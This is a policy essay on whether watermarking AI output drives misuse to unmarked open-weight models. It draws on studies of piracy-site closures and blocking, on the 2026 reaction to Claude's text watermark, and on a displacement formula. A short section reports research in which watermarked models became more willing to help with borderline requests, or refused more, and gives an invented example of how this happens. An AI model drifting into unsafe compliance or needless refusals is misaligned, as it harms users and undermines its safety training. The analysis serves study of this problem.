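A released open-weight model is the closest counterpart to the single open copy in Biddle and colleagues' argument. Once one developer publishes the weights and download sites pass them on, nobody can recall them. Misusers who download the model need no skill in removing marks, just as people who download a cracked game need not know how to crack it. In one way the model is worse than a cracked film, because it can produce an unlimited amount of new unmarked content.

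In other ways an unmarked open-weight model is a weaker threat than a pirated copy. A cracked film is identical to the paid one, but the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by several months on most measurements. The user also has to run the model or find a service that will, which deters some people, as the bypass that compromises Windows security deters some pirates. Unlike a pirated copy, an unmarked model can be released legally and without breaking any protection, so how soon a comparable one appears depends on how fast open-weight developers catch up, not on how strong the mark is.

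That delay is the nearest equivalent to Denuvo's protected weeks, because a misuser has no unmarked model to switch to while only closed models can do a job. Open-weight models can already produce deceptive letters, essays and still photographs, and in that respect marking closed models resembles putting DRM on downloads when every song was also on CD. Long automated operations are still more like a newly released game, although many of the messages they post are too short to need a mark.

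Delay also protects game publishers more than it protects the targets of scams. A pirate who has to wait three months for a crack may lose interest in the game, and by then the publisher has made most of its money from it. A scam letter that convinces people this year will still convince people in several years, so the first open-weight model able to write it will stay useful to scammers however far closed models advance.

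## Closing and blocking piracy sites: how much use moved elsewhere

Since 2011, governments and courts have closed or blocked hundreds of piracy sites, and economists have tracked what some of their visitors did next. Much of the data comes from market research companies, which reward volunteers for installing software that records the websites they visit. Researchers can see whether someone who lost access to one pirate site went to another, started visiting a paid service or did neither.

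The effect of a closure depends partly on what the site held. A cyberlocker stores pirated files, so closing it destroys those copies. A torrent site indexes the small files that let users download from one another. A linking site holds a searchable catalogue of links to films on cyberlockers, so closing it only makes those films harder to find. Blocking a site does even less, because the site stays online and only customers of internet providers in one country lose access.

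### Megaupload

American authorities shut down Megaupload, one of the largest cyberlockers, on 19 January 2012. It held 25 petabytes of files, mostly pirated, and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. Because every country lost access at once, *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared countries that had relied on it to different degrees. In December 2011, fewer than 2% of American internet users had visited Megaupload or its streaming site, compared with 17% in Spain. If the closure led pirates to buy legally, digital film sales should have risen most in countries like Spain.

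After Megaupload closed, digital film sales rose more in countries where more people had used it. Danaher and Smith collected weekly digital sales and rentals in 12 countries from three major film studios. In their model, a country where a share $m$ of internet users had visited Megaupload sold $e^{\beta m}$ times as many films after the closure as it otherwise would have. They estimated $\beta$ at about 2.5 to 3.2, which implies that sales rose by 5–6% in the United States and by more than half in Spain, from a small base. Across all 12 countries, digital revenue was 6.5–8.5% higher over the 18 weeks after the closure. They found no such pattern when they ran the same test on the following winter, when nothing comparable had closed.

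That is a useful gain for the studios, but it came from very few of Megaupload's visitors. The two sites had about 24 million visitors a month in these countries, and the closure led to 53,000–66,000 extra sales and rentals a week, or about one a month for every hundred visitors. The true figure must be higher, since this one leaves out other studios, DVDs and cinemas, but it is unlikely that anywhere near most visitors bought or rented more.

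Danaher and Smith did not measure how many people moved to other pirate sites. Within days of Megaupload's closure, the rival cyberlockers Filesonic and Fileserve stopped letting anyone but the uploader download a file (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, *Catch Me if You Can*, 2018). The closure therefore probably moved less piracy to other sites than it would have if these rivals had carried on as before.

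Closing Megaupload had a different effect on cinemas. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and box office movie revenues*, compared films that had been available on the site with films that had not. The closure reduced box office revenue on average, and only films that opened in a large number of cinemas gained from it. One explanation is that people who had watched a small film illegally used to recommend it to others. Zhang similarly found that sharing helped obscure albums.

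### Linking sites in Germany and Brazil

On 8 June 2011, German police seized kino.to, a linking site with about 79% of visits to pirate streaming sites in the country. Aguiar and colleagues followed the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany throughout that year and compared them with 5,000 each in France, Italy and the UK, who had hardly ever used kino.to. The closure reduced German visits to pirate sites by only 4.5% overall, and by about 27% among people who had used kino.to. Those people showed little sign of turning to cinemas, paid online services or DVDs instead.

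Kino.to received 79% of total pirate visits, and only its own users visited it, so it must have received at least 79% of their pirate visits. If none of them had moved to other sites, their pirate visits would have fallen by at least 79%. They fell by 27%, so other sites replaced about two-thirds of the lost visits ((79 − 27) / 79 = 66%). If kino.to's users had visited no other pirate sites before, the share would be 73%. The estimate is rough because the 27% is an average effect across users, while the 79% is a share of total visits.

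Over the next six months a surviving rival, movie2k.to, and a new site, kinoX.to, each took about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. An earlier version of the work, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert's *Online copyright enforcement, consumer behavior and market structure*, described the fall in piracy as significant but short-lived.

The closure also affected people who had never used kino.to. Those who read a news article about it increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. These readers may already have been more interested in piracy than others. But the rise came mainly from readers of articles that named alternative sites or suggested that viewers need not fear prosecution, so the articles themselves probably had some effect.

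In Brazil, more of a closed site's visitors turned to a paid service. Federal police closed MegafilmesHD, a linking site with 60 million visits a month, in November 2015. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) tracked 2,557 Brazilians for three months before and three months after the closure, comparing heavy users of the site with light users and non-users. The closure led the site's users to visit other linking sites 20% more often and spend 61% more time on them. They also visited Netflix 6% more often and spent 11% more time there.

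Averaged over the whole panel, time on MegafilmesHD fell by 56 minutes a month per person, and time on other linking sites rose by 22 minutes. So at most 39% of the lost time moved to those sites, and probably less, since their use was growing anyway. Counted in visits, the limit is 67%. Some of the extra visits were probably people trying unfamiliar sites, because the shift to other sites shrank over the three months.

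### Blocking one site and blocking many

Blocking a single site has had little effect. Dutch courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then a leading torrent site. Poort, Leenheer and colleagues studied the result in *Baywatch* (2014), using a consumer survey and download monitoring. A small group said they downloaded less or had stopped, but the share of the Dutch population downloading from illegal sources did not change. Poort told the piracy news site TorrentFreak (2014) that getting round the block took no more knowledge than illegal downloading itself. Users only had to bookmark one of the many copies of the site.

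UK courts ordered the main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014, which came close to an experiment on whether the number of blocked sites matters. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) looked at the three months before and after each wave. Because the blocks applied to nearly everyone, there was no unaffected group for comparison, so the study tested whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their habits more than light users and non-users.

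A later working paper by several of the same researchers repeated the method in India and Brazil, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

| Block | Sites blocked | Visits to paid legal sites | Visits to other pirate sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, 2012 | 1 | No lasting change | Rose |
| UK, 2013 | 19 | +8% | Fell at cyberlockers, no clear change at torrent sites |
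| UK, 2014 | 53 | +7% to +12% | Fell |
| India, 2019 | 380 | +8.1% | No significant rise |
| India, 2020 | 173 | +3.1% | No significant rise |
| Brazil, 2021 | 174 | +5.2% | Rose |

Even in 2012, most of the lost visits did not reappear on other sites in the data. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay went from 231 visits a month to 12, while their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. After allowing for a general decline in torrent use, other torrent sites replaced only about a fifth of the lost visits. The rest could reflect less piracy, or visits to copies of The Pirate Bay that the tracking company did not count. The Dutch experience makes uncounted copies a plausible explanation.

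Danaher and colleagues considered two reasons why blocking many sites works better. It might frighten pirates by signalling that the authorities are serious, or it might make unblocked copies too much trouble to find. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but in 2013 visits fell only at cyberlockers, not at torrent sites. The blocks had included sites that link to cyberlockers but not to torrents, so extra effort explains the pattern better than fear.

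The percentage increases in legal use start from a small base. The 2014 blocks led each affected user to make, on average, 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits a month to paid streaming sites, or one every four to six months. By a rough count from the published averages, the same users made about five fewer visits a month to the blocked sites, so they made one extra legal visit for every 20 to 30 pirate visits lost. The remaining lost visits mostly did not reappear on the other pirate sites that the researchers tracked, but the software recorded only computers and would have missed a move to phones.

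The research centre behind the Megaupload, UK, Indian and Brazilian studies receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking. TorrentFreak puts the total at several million dollars since 2012. The centre's researchers say they work independently, and they published the finding that blocking The Pirate Bay had not increased legal viewing. Still, there is less independent evidence that blocking increases paid viewing than the number of studies suggests.

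Italy has since tried much faster blocking. Under Piracy Shield, a system aimed at illegal football streams, internet providers must block a reported address within 30 minutes. Pekic (2025), in *Italy*, reports that the football streaming service DAZN had no more users or viewing time in 2024 than in 2023, despite thousands of blocks. This is weak evidence about the effect of blocking because there is no comparison group, and other things may have reduced DAZN's audience that year. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes data that point to some fall in illegal viewing.

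The damage to other sites is clearer. Piracy Monitor's *Italy* reports that by June 2025 Piracy Shield was blocking 10,918 internet addresses and 18,849 domain names, and researchers had confirmed harm to more than 500 unrelated websites. Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed the blocking records and traced the harm to blocks on addresses that many sites share. The think tank CEPS (2026) argues that rights holders are quick to ask for blocking because internet companies and users bear its costs.

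### Laws aimed at users, and how long any effect lasts

Some governments have pursued the people who download instead of the sites. In April 2009, a Swedish law based on an EU directive made it easier for rights holders to take file sharers to court. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, using internet traffic as a stand-in for file sharing. Over the first six months, traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36%. An earlier version, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on sales of cinema tickets or DVDs.

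Under France's HADOPI law, people received warnings for their first two offences and could face penalties, such as losing their internet connection, for the third. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, compared iTunes sales in France with those in other European countries and found that French sales rose by 20–25% as consumers became aware of the law. The effect on films again seems to have been smaller, since a study of similar laws in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue.

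These music results are larger than those from any of the site closures. This may be partly because a penalty for downloading applies on every site, so users can't avoid it by switching. A law against fraud similarly applies whichever model a scammer uses, whereas a marking duty applies to the model itself.

The Swedish gains disappeared after about six months, which Danaher and colleagues attribute to lax enforcement. Most of the site studies stop too early to detect such a decline. The UK studies cover three months after each block, and the Megaupload study covers 18 weeks. Brett Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because tracking companies lose so many volunteers over time. TorrentFreak also mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen blocked sites in which the effect wore off, as it did with kino.to. Measurements from the first few months of a rule may therefore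 understate how much use eventually moves.

### Displacement in other kinds of crime

The standard review of crime displacement is by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, who examined evaluations of crime-prevention projects in 2009. They found that crime usually did not move, and that where it did, less tended to move than was prevented. In some cases crime also fell in places the projects had not covered.

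Most projects of that kind change a physical place, so a burglar who finds better locks on one street has to travel to another, whereas an internet user may find an alternative with one search. Aguiar and colleagues cite other research that is less reassuring. Stronger enforcement sometimes shifts crime to another time or place, and crackdowns that weaken established criminals can draw in new ones. International cooperation against cybercrime reduced attacks overall but diverted some to countries that had not joined. A marking duty in the EU and California could have a similar effect if people who misuse AI turn to foreign services that ignore it.

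### Substitutes and the effort of finding them

How many people move depends first on how many usable alternatives remain. Blocking 19 or more sites in the UK worked better than blocking one, but the number blocked is not a reliable guide by itself. India's first wave covered 380 sites and Brazil's 174, but visits to unblocked sites rose only in Brazil. People also need to know about and trust the alternatives, because an unfamiliar pirate site may be hard to use or carry malware.

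A rule that requires marking only for the largest closed models is like blocking The Pirate Bay alone. The EU duty is closer to the 2014 blocks because it also covers hosted services that run open-weight models. In practice, the similarity will hold only if small services comply, and fewer than half of the image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested before the duty began marked anything. No marking rule can match the closure of Megaupload, because nobody can recall released weights. A rule for download sites could only make the weights harder to find.

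Small obstacles can still change what casual users do. Danaher and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched more films legally after pirate links moved down their search results. They also cite a study in which removing pirated e-books from websites and search results raised sales of those titles by 15%. Running a model at home takes much more effort than opening a copy of The Pirate Bay, so a student with an essay due is less likely to do it than a pirate was to switch sites. That comparison does not hold for hosted open-weight services, which take no more effort to use than any other website.

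Publicity can remove much of the effort of finding an alternative. Readers learned where else to go from coverage of the kino.to raid, and they will learn about unmarked models the same way if coverage of marking rules names them.

### How committed the user is

After the UK blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its heaviest users nearly tripled their visits to sites selling VPNs, services that hide a user's location and so get round a block. Lighter users' visits barely changed. In Brazil, professional and urban users moved to other pirate sites more than other users did, perhaps because they were better at finding them. The Brazilian groups were small and Danaher and colleagues did not correct for testing many groups at once, so these differences are only suggestive.

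Using a VPN to reach a blocked site is the closest piracy equivalent to removing a mark, because the user keeps the original source and gets around the restriction. Both are alternatives to switching, so a pirate who already has a VPN doesn't need another site when one is blocked.

After UK internet providers blocked pirate sites in 2014, the heaviest users of those sites cut their visits to other, unblocked pirate sites by about two-thirds. Some of that fall is probably a statistical effect, since people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next. But some of these users may have visited pirate sites often only because it was convenient, rather than out of commitment.

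AI misusers vary more than piracy users in how hard they will work to find another tool. Dark-web offenders already go to a lot of trouble to avoid closed services, and a propaganda unit has staff whose job is to find alternatives. A teenager making a fake picture of a classmate may give up at the first difficulty. A few misusers also produce much of the content, as repeat requesters did on Grok. If these heavy users switch while casual users give up, the share of misuse that moves will be much larger than the share of misusers who move.

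### The missing legal alternative

Pirates who are willing to pay can watch legally instead, and some did where a good paid service existed, as in Britain, which had Netflix by 2014. Germany in 2011 had no flat-rate streaming service like those already popular in America, and the closure of kino.to led to hardly any legal viewing. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a country where legal streaming was still underdeveloped. Blocking cut internet traffic there but did not significantly increase the use of paid services, and television viewing rose by only two and a half minutes.

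Price matters as well. In the Brazilian study, unemployed users increased their time on Netflix less than others did, and students' visits showed a similar but weaker pattern.

People who commit fraud or make sexual fakes of others without their consent have no legal substitute to buy. That makes those who cannot accept the mark more likely to look for an unmarked model. They can also go back to methods that need no AI, such as scripts they write themselves or old photographs with false captions. That would reduce the misuse of AI but might not reduce fraud.

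Of the main kinds of misuse, the piracy results are most likely to apply to coursework, because students have a legitimate alternative. They can write the essay themselves or use AI as the course allows. Students with the least time or confidence will find this hardest, as the poorest pirates found it hardest to pay for Netflix.

### A closed site and a marked model

When a piracy site closes, all its users have to choose something else, but misusers can keep using a marked model if they expect nobody to check for the mark. So the estimate that about two-thirds of kino.to's lost visits moved to other sites applies, at most, to the misusers whom the mark drives away, not to everyone who was using closed models when marking began.

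## What marking costs ordinary users

Most people who write with a closed model do not want to deceive anyone, but the provider marks their text too. How much they mind matters because a provider that expects to lose customers has a reason to mark as little as the law allows. The first large test of their reaction came in August 2026, when Anthropic announced a watermark for text from its new Claude models.

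### The reaction to Claude's watermark

Anthropic's watermark applies worldwide, and no customer can opt out. Raschka wondered why Anthropic did not limit it to users in the EU, since it acts only when the model generates text and needs no separate training. Someone pointed out that the AI Act can also cover output used in the EU. Anthropic's stated reason is that it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

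Writers were the first to object. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the Daring Fireball blogger John Gruber recalls guessing that Anthropic would hide invisible characters in the text, because its announcement did not describe the method. He was no happier to learn that the mark is made through the choice of words. In *RIP Claude* (2026), the Rands in Repose blogger, who also wrote the management book *Managing Humans*, says he writes his own prose but uses Claude for editing and research. He feared that proofreading or translation would put an AI mark on his own work, called the policy "aggressively writer-hostile" and began looking for another writing tool. He did not mind a mark on code, since he does not claim to have written it.

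His readers disagreed. One saw no problem for anyone who does not pass off a model's text as their own. Another wanted him to stop using AI even for small edits, and compared any use of it to a pub watering down its beer.

Business Insider found dozens of people on X who said they had cancelled Claude subscriptions over the watermark, and spoke to four of them, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026). A Chinese account of the same article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), gives more of their reasons. A public-policy worker on a plan costing at least $100 a month worried that using Claude to translate or check spelling would leave a mark in his own writing, and was moving to the coding tool Cursor and to Grok. A Czech freelance developer feared that marked code could trigger penalty clauses in his contracts,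 and had started looking at Chinese providers. Another developer had cancelled in July for other reasons and said the watermark confirmed his decision.

Anthropic told Business Insider that overall cancellations had not risen since the announcement. This is the company's own account, but there is little public evidence of a mass departure. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that people regularly announce cancellations on X, and that some of them also cited an unrelated newspaper story about the family of Anthropic's chief executive.

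Most of these people had probably never received watermarked text from Claude. On 14 August Anthropic was still saying that "future Claude models" would add the watermark. Google had been watermarking text in its Gemini app since 2024 and had met far less protest. The August protest was therefore a response to an announcement, and later usage is a better guide to how people respond to the watermark itself.

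### Whether anyone moved

The research firm Similarweb estimates website visits from a panel of users. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports 950 million visits to Claude's website in August, 2% fewer than in July. Visits had been almost level since May, so August was not a sharp break. In October, the second full month in which Anthropic's newest models carried the watermark, visits rose 23.8% to a record 1.25 billion (凤凰网, *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini*, 2026).

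If users were taking the Czech developer's route, Chinese services would grow. Visits to DeepSeek's website rose 4.7% in October to 328 million, an increase of about 15 million, while Claude gained about 240 million. These figures exclude mobile apps, programming interfaces and other companies' copies of DeepSeek's models, so they can't rule out a small movement to unmarked open-weight models.

Ramp, a corporate card company, records which AI firms its American business customers pay. The table combines four of its monthly reports: Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Some entries are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reported. SpaceXAI is the new name of Grok's developer, xAI.

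| Month, 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI | Paying SpaceXAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 3.1% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 4.0% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | Not reported |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 4.1% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 6.3% |

Anthropic's growth paused in August and September. OpenAI also barely grew in August, which suggests the whole market was slow that month, but it gained a little in September while Anthropic did not. Both effects are under a percentage point, and Anthropic was growing again by October. SpaceXAI's jump fits the public-policy worker's move to Grok, but it came two months after the announcement, when Anthropic was also gaining customers. Kharazian attributes the jump to SpaceXAI's coding tools and a popular agent. It is unclear whether Grok's text carries a watermark.

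Few firms turned to open-weight models. In August, Ramp estimated that 3.6% of businesses used them, which is probably too high because the estimate counts every customer of services that offer both open-weight and closed models.

Spending figures give Anthropic's critics slightly more support. In October, businesses' spending on Anthropic's models rose by 0.5%, against 2.1% for OpenAI's. But prices were falling quickly, and some companies had told their staff to use cheaper models. Growth in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also slowed, but the watermark cannot be the cause. 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (2026) reports that monthly growth in the tool's estimated revenue had dropped to 5.2% by 10 August, the day the complaints began. It also mentions usage limits and competition from OpenAI's Codex as reasons for leaving.

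None of these sources could detect a small loss. A loss of 100,000 people would have been less than 0.1% of the 111 million who visited Claude's website in August. Ramp's figures also leave out novelists and freelancers who pay with a personal card, and they were among the people who complained most.

### What users had said they would do

OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier but never released it. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported the results of OpenAI's April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, and 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations. But another survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people around the world favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. Many people apparently want to know when others use AI but would rather not have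 their own use detected.

OpenAI asked about a rival without a watermark, which was close to the real situation in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* notes that OpenAI's marking then centred on images and audio. In October, OpenAI announced marks for text, but only for the EU. An American who disliked Claude's watermark could therefore switch within minutes to ChatGPT, a product of similar quality.

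If 30% of Claude's users had reacted as the survey suggests, and each had cut their visits by a quarter, total visits would have fallen by 7.5%. They fell by 2% in August, when many people are on holiday, and by October they were 32% above the August level. This growth could hide some departures, since nobody knows how many visits Claude would have had without the watermark, but it is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as OpenAI feared.

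Several things could explain the difference. It is easy to tell a survey that you would use a product less, and "less" may mean only slightly less. The survey also drew people's attention to the watermark, whereas many Claude users have probably never heard of it. And the many programmers who use Claude have less to worry about than writers, because code allows few free choices of wording and so carries little of the watermark. If surveys overstate how much honest users would cut back, they may also overstate how much misusers would, although a fraudster has more to lose from a mark than someone who dislikes it on principle.

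### The quality of marked text

Tests have found almost no difference in quality for readers. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, sent some of Gemini's live traffic to a model with the SynthID-Text watermark and compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The rates for marked and unmarked text showed no statistically significant difference across about 20 million responses. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side in a controlled study saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on Claude's content, creativity or readability.

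A thumbs-up rating, however, shows whether an answer satisfied the person who asked, and is a poor measure of whether the model became more willing to help with something dangerous. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) studied this in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, using four models and two kinds of watermark: the type Scott Aaronson proposed, and one that makes the model favour words from a secret list. Some models became more helpful but less safe, while others became too cautious and refused more.

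This may seem odd for Aaronson's scheme, which leaves the probability of each word unchanged on average. The average is over many different contexts, and some contexts recur constantly. Suppose the keyed numbers depend only on the few words before, and every reply begins after the same hidden marker. The first word of every reply then gets the same numbers:

1. Given a borderline request, a model would open with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time.
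2. The key happens to give "Sorry" the number 0.5 and "Sure" the number 0.99.
3. The scheme picks the word with the larger $r^{1/p}$. For "Sorry" that is $0.5^{1/0.9} \approx 0.46$, and for "Sure" it is $0.99^{1/0.1} \approx 0.90$.
4. The model opens with "Sure" for every such request, when it should have refused nine times out of ten.

This is an invented example of one way the problem could arise, and a provider can avoid it by not applying the watermark in contexts that repeat. Verma and colleagues found that safety and helpfulness scores also return to their original level or better if the model writes two to four marked answers and a second model picks the best, though this multiplies the computation needed for each answer. The study did not test SynthID-Text, Gemini or Claude, so it gives providers a reason to check refusals but does not show that watermarking has made those products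 less safe.

### When the mark ends up in human writing

Editing leaves much less of a mark than the August complaints assumed. When Claude only corrects grammar, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the watermark can be only in the corrections. Under Aaronson's scoring, an unmarked 1,000-word article scores about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32. If Claude changes 30 words, and each was an even choice between two options, the score rises by 15, or half a standard deviation, which no detector could distinguish from chance.

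Translation is different, because Claude chooses every word. If a quarter of those words are even choices between two options, a 1,000-word translation scores about 125 above normal, or four standard deviations. The mark is as strong as on an article that Claude wrote from scratch, and Anthropic confirms that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

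EU law did not require a mark for several of the uses that people complained about, because the European Commission's guidelines exempt translations, standard editing and source code. Anthropic watermarks all text its models produce, whatever the task. Exempting some tasks would require software to judge each request correctly. An exemption would also be easy to abuse. A propagandist could write a crude draft in Russian, or have another model write it, and get polished, unmarked English from Claude by asking for a translation. Marking translations gives that propagandist more reason to switch to an unmarked model, and it also burdens honest translators.

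The law also places few duties on the writer. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the separate EU duty to tell readers about AI-generated text generally applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, it doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A novelist who uses Claude as a copy-editor therefore need not tell readers, though a detector might reveal Claude's involvement if the edits were heavy.

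### Suspicion of people who use AI

The effect of marking on ordinary users depends partly on how people treat someone they know has used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which participants judged people such as professors and job applicants. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the effect. Participants trusted people even less when someone else exposed their AI use.

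In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found a similar penalty in the workplace. Participants rated employees who used AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other kinds of help. Evaluators who often used AI were less harsh, so the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal.

These experiments support the freelancers' fear, because a mark lets somebody else expose them. But most clients cannot read the mark, because they have no access to the text detector. Anthropic gives access to educational organisations, so students run a greater risk than freelancers. If a university checked 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 100 of them. Anthropic has not published the false alarm rate for its detector.

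Students writing in a second language are the most exposed to harm from marking, since they have the most reason to translate or rewrite with AI. OpenAI said in 2024 that text watermarking could stigmatise AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers. A university can reduce the harm by treating a detected mark as a reason to ask how a student used AI, not as proof of cheating.

### Privacy and small providers

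Claude's text watermark carries no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and the signed metadata on Claude's files does not identify anyone. The unique identifier that California requires in images could be worse for users' privacy. Checking for a mark can also reduce privacy, because anyone using a detector that runs on a provider's servers must send the text there.

For a large provider, watermarking costs little to run. Anthropic says it produces no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed. Fixed costs are a bigger problem for a small company, which must choose a method, offer a detector and document both, however few customers it has. *Anthropic's new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance* (Borak, 2026) suggests that companies building on Claude may be able to rely on its marks. Anthropic tells them to assess their own obligations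 but has promised technical guidance.

A small app built on a marked closed model gets most of what it needs to comply from the model, while one that runs an open-weight model has to add the watermark itself. The marking requirement may therefore push small businesses that want to obey the law towards closed models, whereas critics expect it to push misusers towards open-weight ones. The size of this effect on small businesses is unknown, but Google's free watermarking code for open-weight models should reduce it.

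### Why marking alone costs more

A provider's losses depend on what its rivals do, as the wording of OpenAI's survey question implied. Suppose two providers of equal quality have 100 customers each. Twenty of each provider's customers dislike marks enough to move to an equally good unmarked service. Only three dislike them enough to put up with an open-weight model. These numbers are invented, but they give the following outcomes:

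| | Rival marks | Rival does not mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider marks | Provider 97, rival 97 | Provider 80, rival 120 |
| Provider does not mark | Provider 120, rival 80 | Provider 100, rival 100 |

A provider keeps more customers by not marking, whatever its rival does. It keeps 120 rather than 97 if the rival marks, and 100 rather than 80 if the rival does not. The same is true for the rival, so neither marks, even if both would accept losing three customers to make their output recognisable. A law that binds both moves them to the top-left cell, where each loses three customers by marking instead of the twenty it would lose by marking alone.

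Anthropic's position was between the two columns. Google already marked its text and other signatories to the EU's Code had promised to do so, but ChatGPT's text stayed unmarked in most of the world. The usage data suggest that Anthropic lost far fewer than 20 in every 100 customers. One reason may be that the people who use Claude most can't easily replace it with a rival, so they would rather accept the mark than leave. Customers may also have expected the rivals to start marking their text.

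The table also shows how a law changes where dissatisfied customers go. If only one provider marks its output, they can move to another closed service, but if every closed service does, they can move only to open-weight models or services that break the law. Far fewer people would leave, but a larger share of them would end up with open-weight models. This matters little for honest users, but fraudsters who switched would also escape the closed providers' monitoring.

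## An estimate of how much misuse moves

Nobody has published a count of the misusers who have switched from marked to unmarked models. *Position* and Nemecek and colleagues both argue that some users will switch, but neither estimates how many. The best available answer is a rough calculation from several inputs, some measured and some guessed. A reader who doubts one of the inputs can change it and recalculate.

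### The formulas and a worked example

Let $c$ be the share of misuse done with models that must now mark their output. A fraction $k$ of these misusers leave the mark in place, $r$ remove it, $s$ switch to an unmarked model and $q$ give up, so $k + r + s + q = 1$. Let $v$ be the share of surviving marks that anyone reads.

Suppose $c = 0.6$, $k = 0.5$, $r = 0.25$, $s = 0.15$, $q = 0.10$ and $v = 0.3$. For every 100 items of misuse before the rule:

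1. Sixty came from models that must now mark, and 40 from unmarked models.
2. Of the 60, misusers leave the mark on 30, remove it from 15, make 9 with an unmarked model instead and abandon 6.
3. Somebody reads the mark on 9 of the 30.
4. That leaves 94 items. The 9 with a mark that somebody reads are 9.6% of them. Unmarked models account for 49, or 52%, up from 40%.

In general, the share of remaining misuse with a mark that somebody reads is

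$\dfrac{ckv}{1-cq}$

and the share that comes from unmarked models is

$\dfrac{1-c+cs}{1-cq}$

The rise from 40% to 52% slightly overstates displacement. If those 9 items had kept their marks and only the 6 abandoned ones had disappeared, the unmarked share would still have risen to 43%, because the total shrank. A more direct measure of displacement is $cs$, here 9% of the original misuse. It cannot exceed $c$, so a rule on closed models cannot displace much of a kind of misuse that rarely involves them.

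Under EU law, $c$ should also include hosted services that run open-weight models, such as nudify sites. Most of those sites probably add no mark, so the cases below use the closed-model shares estimated earlier.

### When the rule reduces harm

Moving misuse to unmarked models does not by itself make a rule harmful. Count the harm from each item made with a closed model as 1. Let $e$ be the part of that harm averted when somebody reads the mark, and $h$ the extra harm from an item whose maker has switched. After the rule, the items that used to come from marked models cause this much harm on average:

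$k(1-ve) + r + s(1+h) = 1 - q - kve + sh$

The rule therefore reduces harm if $q + kve > sh$. With $e = 0.2$, the left side of the worked example is $0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13$ and the right side is $0.15h$, so the rule helps if $h$ is below about 0.87. Because $c$ cancels, it affects how much harm is at stake but not whether the rule helps.

A scam letter does the same damage whichever model wrote it, so $h$ comes mostly from escaping the closed provider's bans. If bans normally stop an operation after it has sent two-thirds of the letters it otherwise would, an operation that escapes them sends 50% more letters, and $h$ is 0.5.

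The test favours the rule in one respect, because it assumes that all the harm disappears when a misuser stops using AI. A scammer who stops may go back to writing scripts by hand. If half the harm remains, only half of $q$ should count.

### What an economic model leaves out

The nearest published model, in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026), covers people who post on a platform that requires them to label AI content. Each creator can work by hand, use AI and say so, or use AI and hide it. Audiences value content less if it is labelled, and this drop is much larger for some than for others. The platform catches some hidden AI use, and then both the platform and the audience penalise the creator.

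In one of the paper's illustrations, a post made by hand earns 1, the platform keeps 30%, and the work costs the creator 0.5, which leaves the creator 0.2. AI does equally good work for 0.1. The platform catches 60% of hidden AI use, and audiences value a post a further 20% less when they learn that AI use was hidden. With no penalty from the platform, 71% of creators hide their AI use, 23% disclose it and 6% work by hand. With a penalty of 0.3 of a post's value, nobody hides it, 57% disclose it and 43% work by hand.

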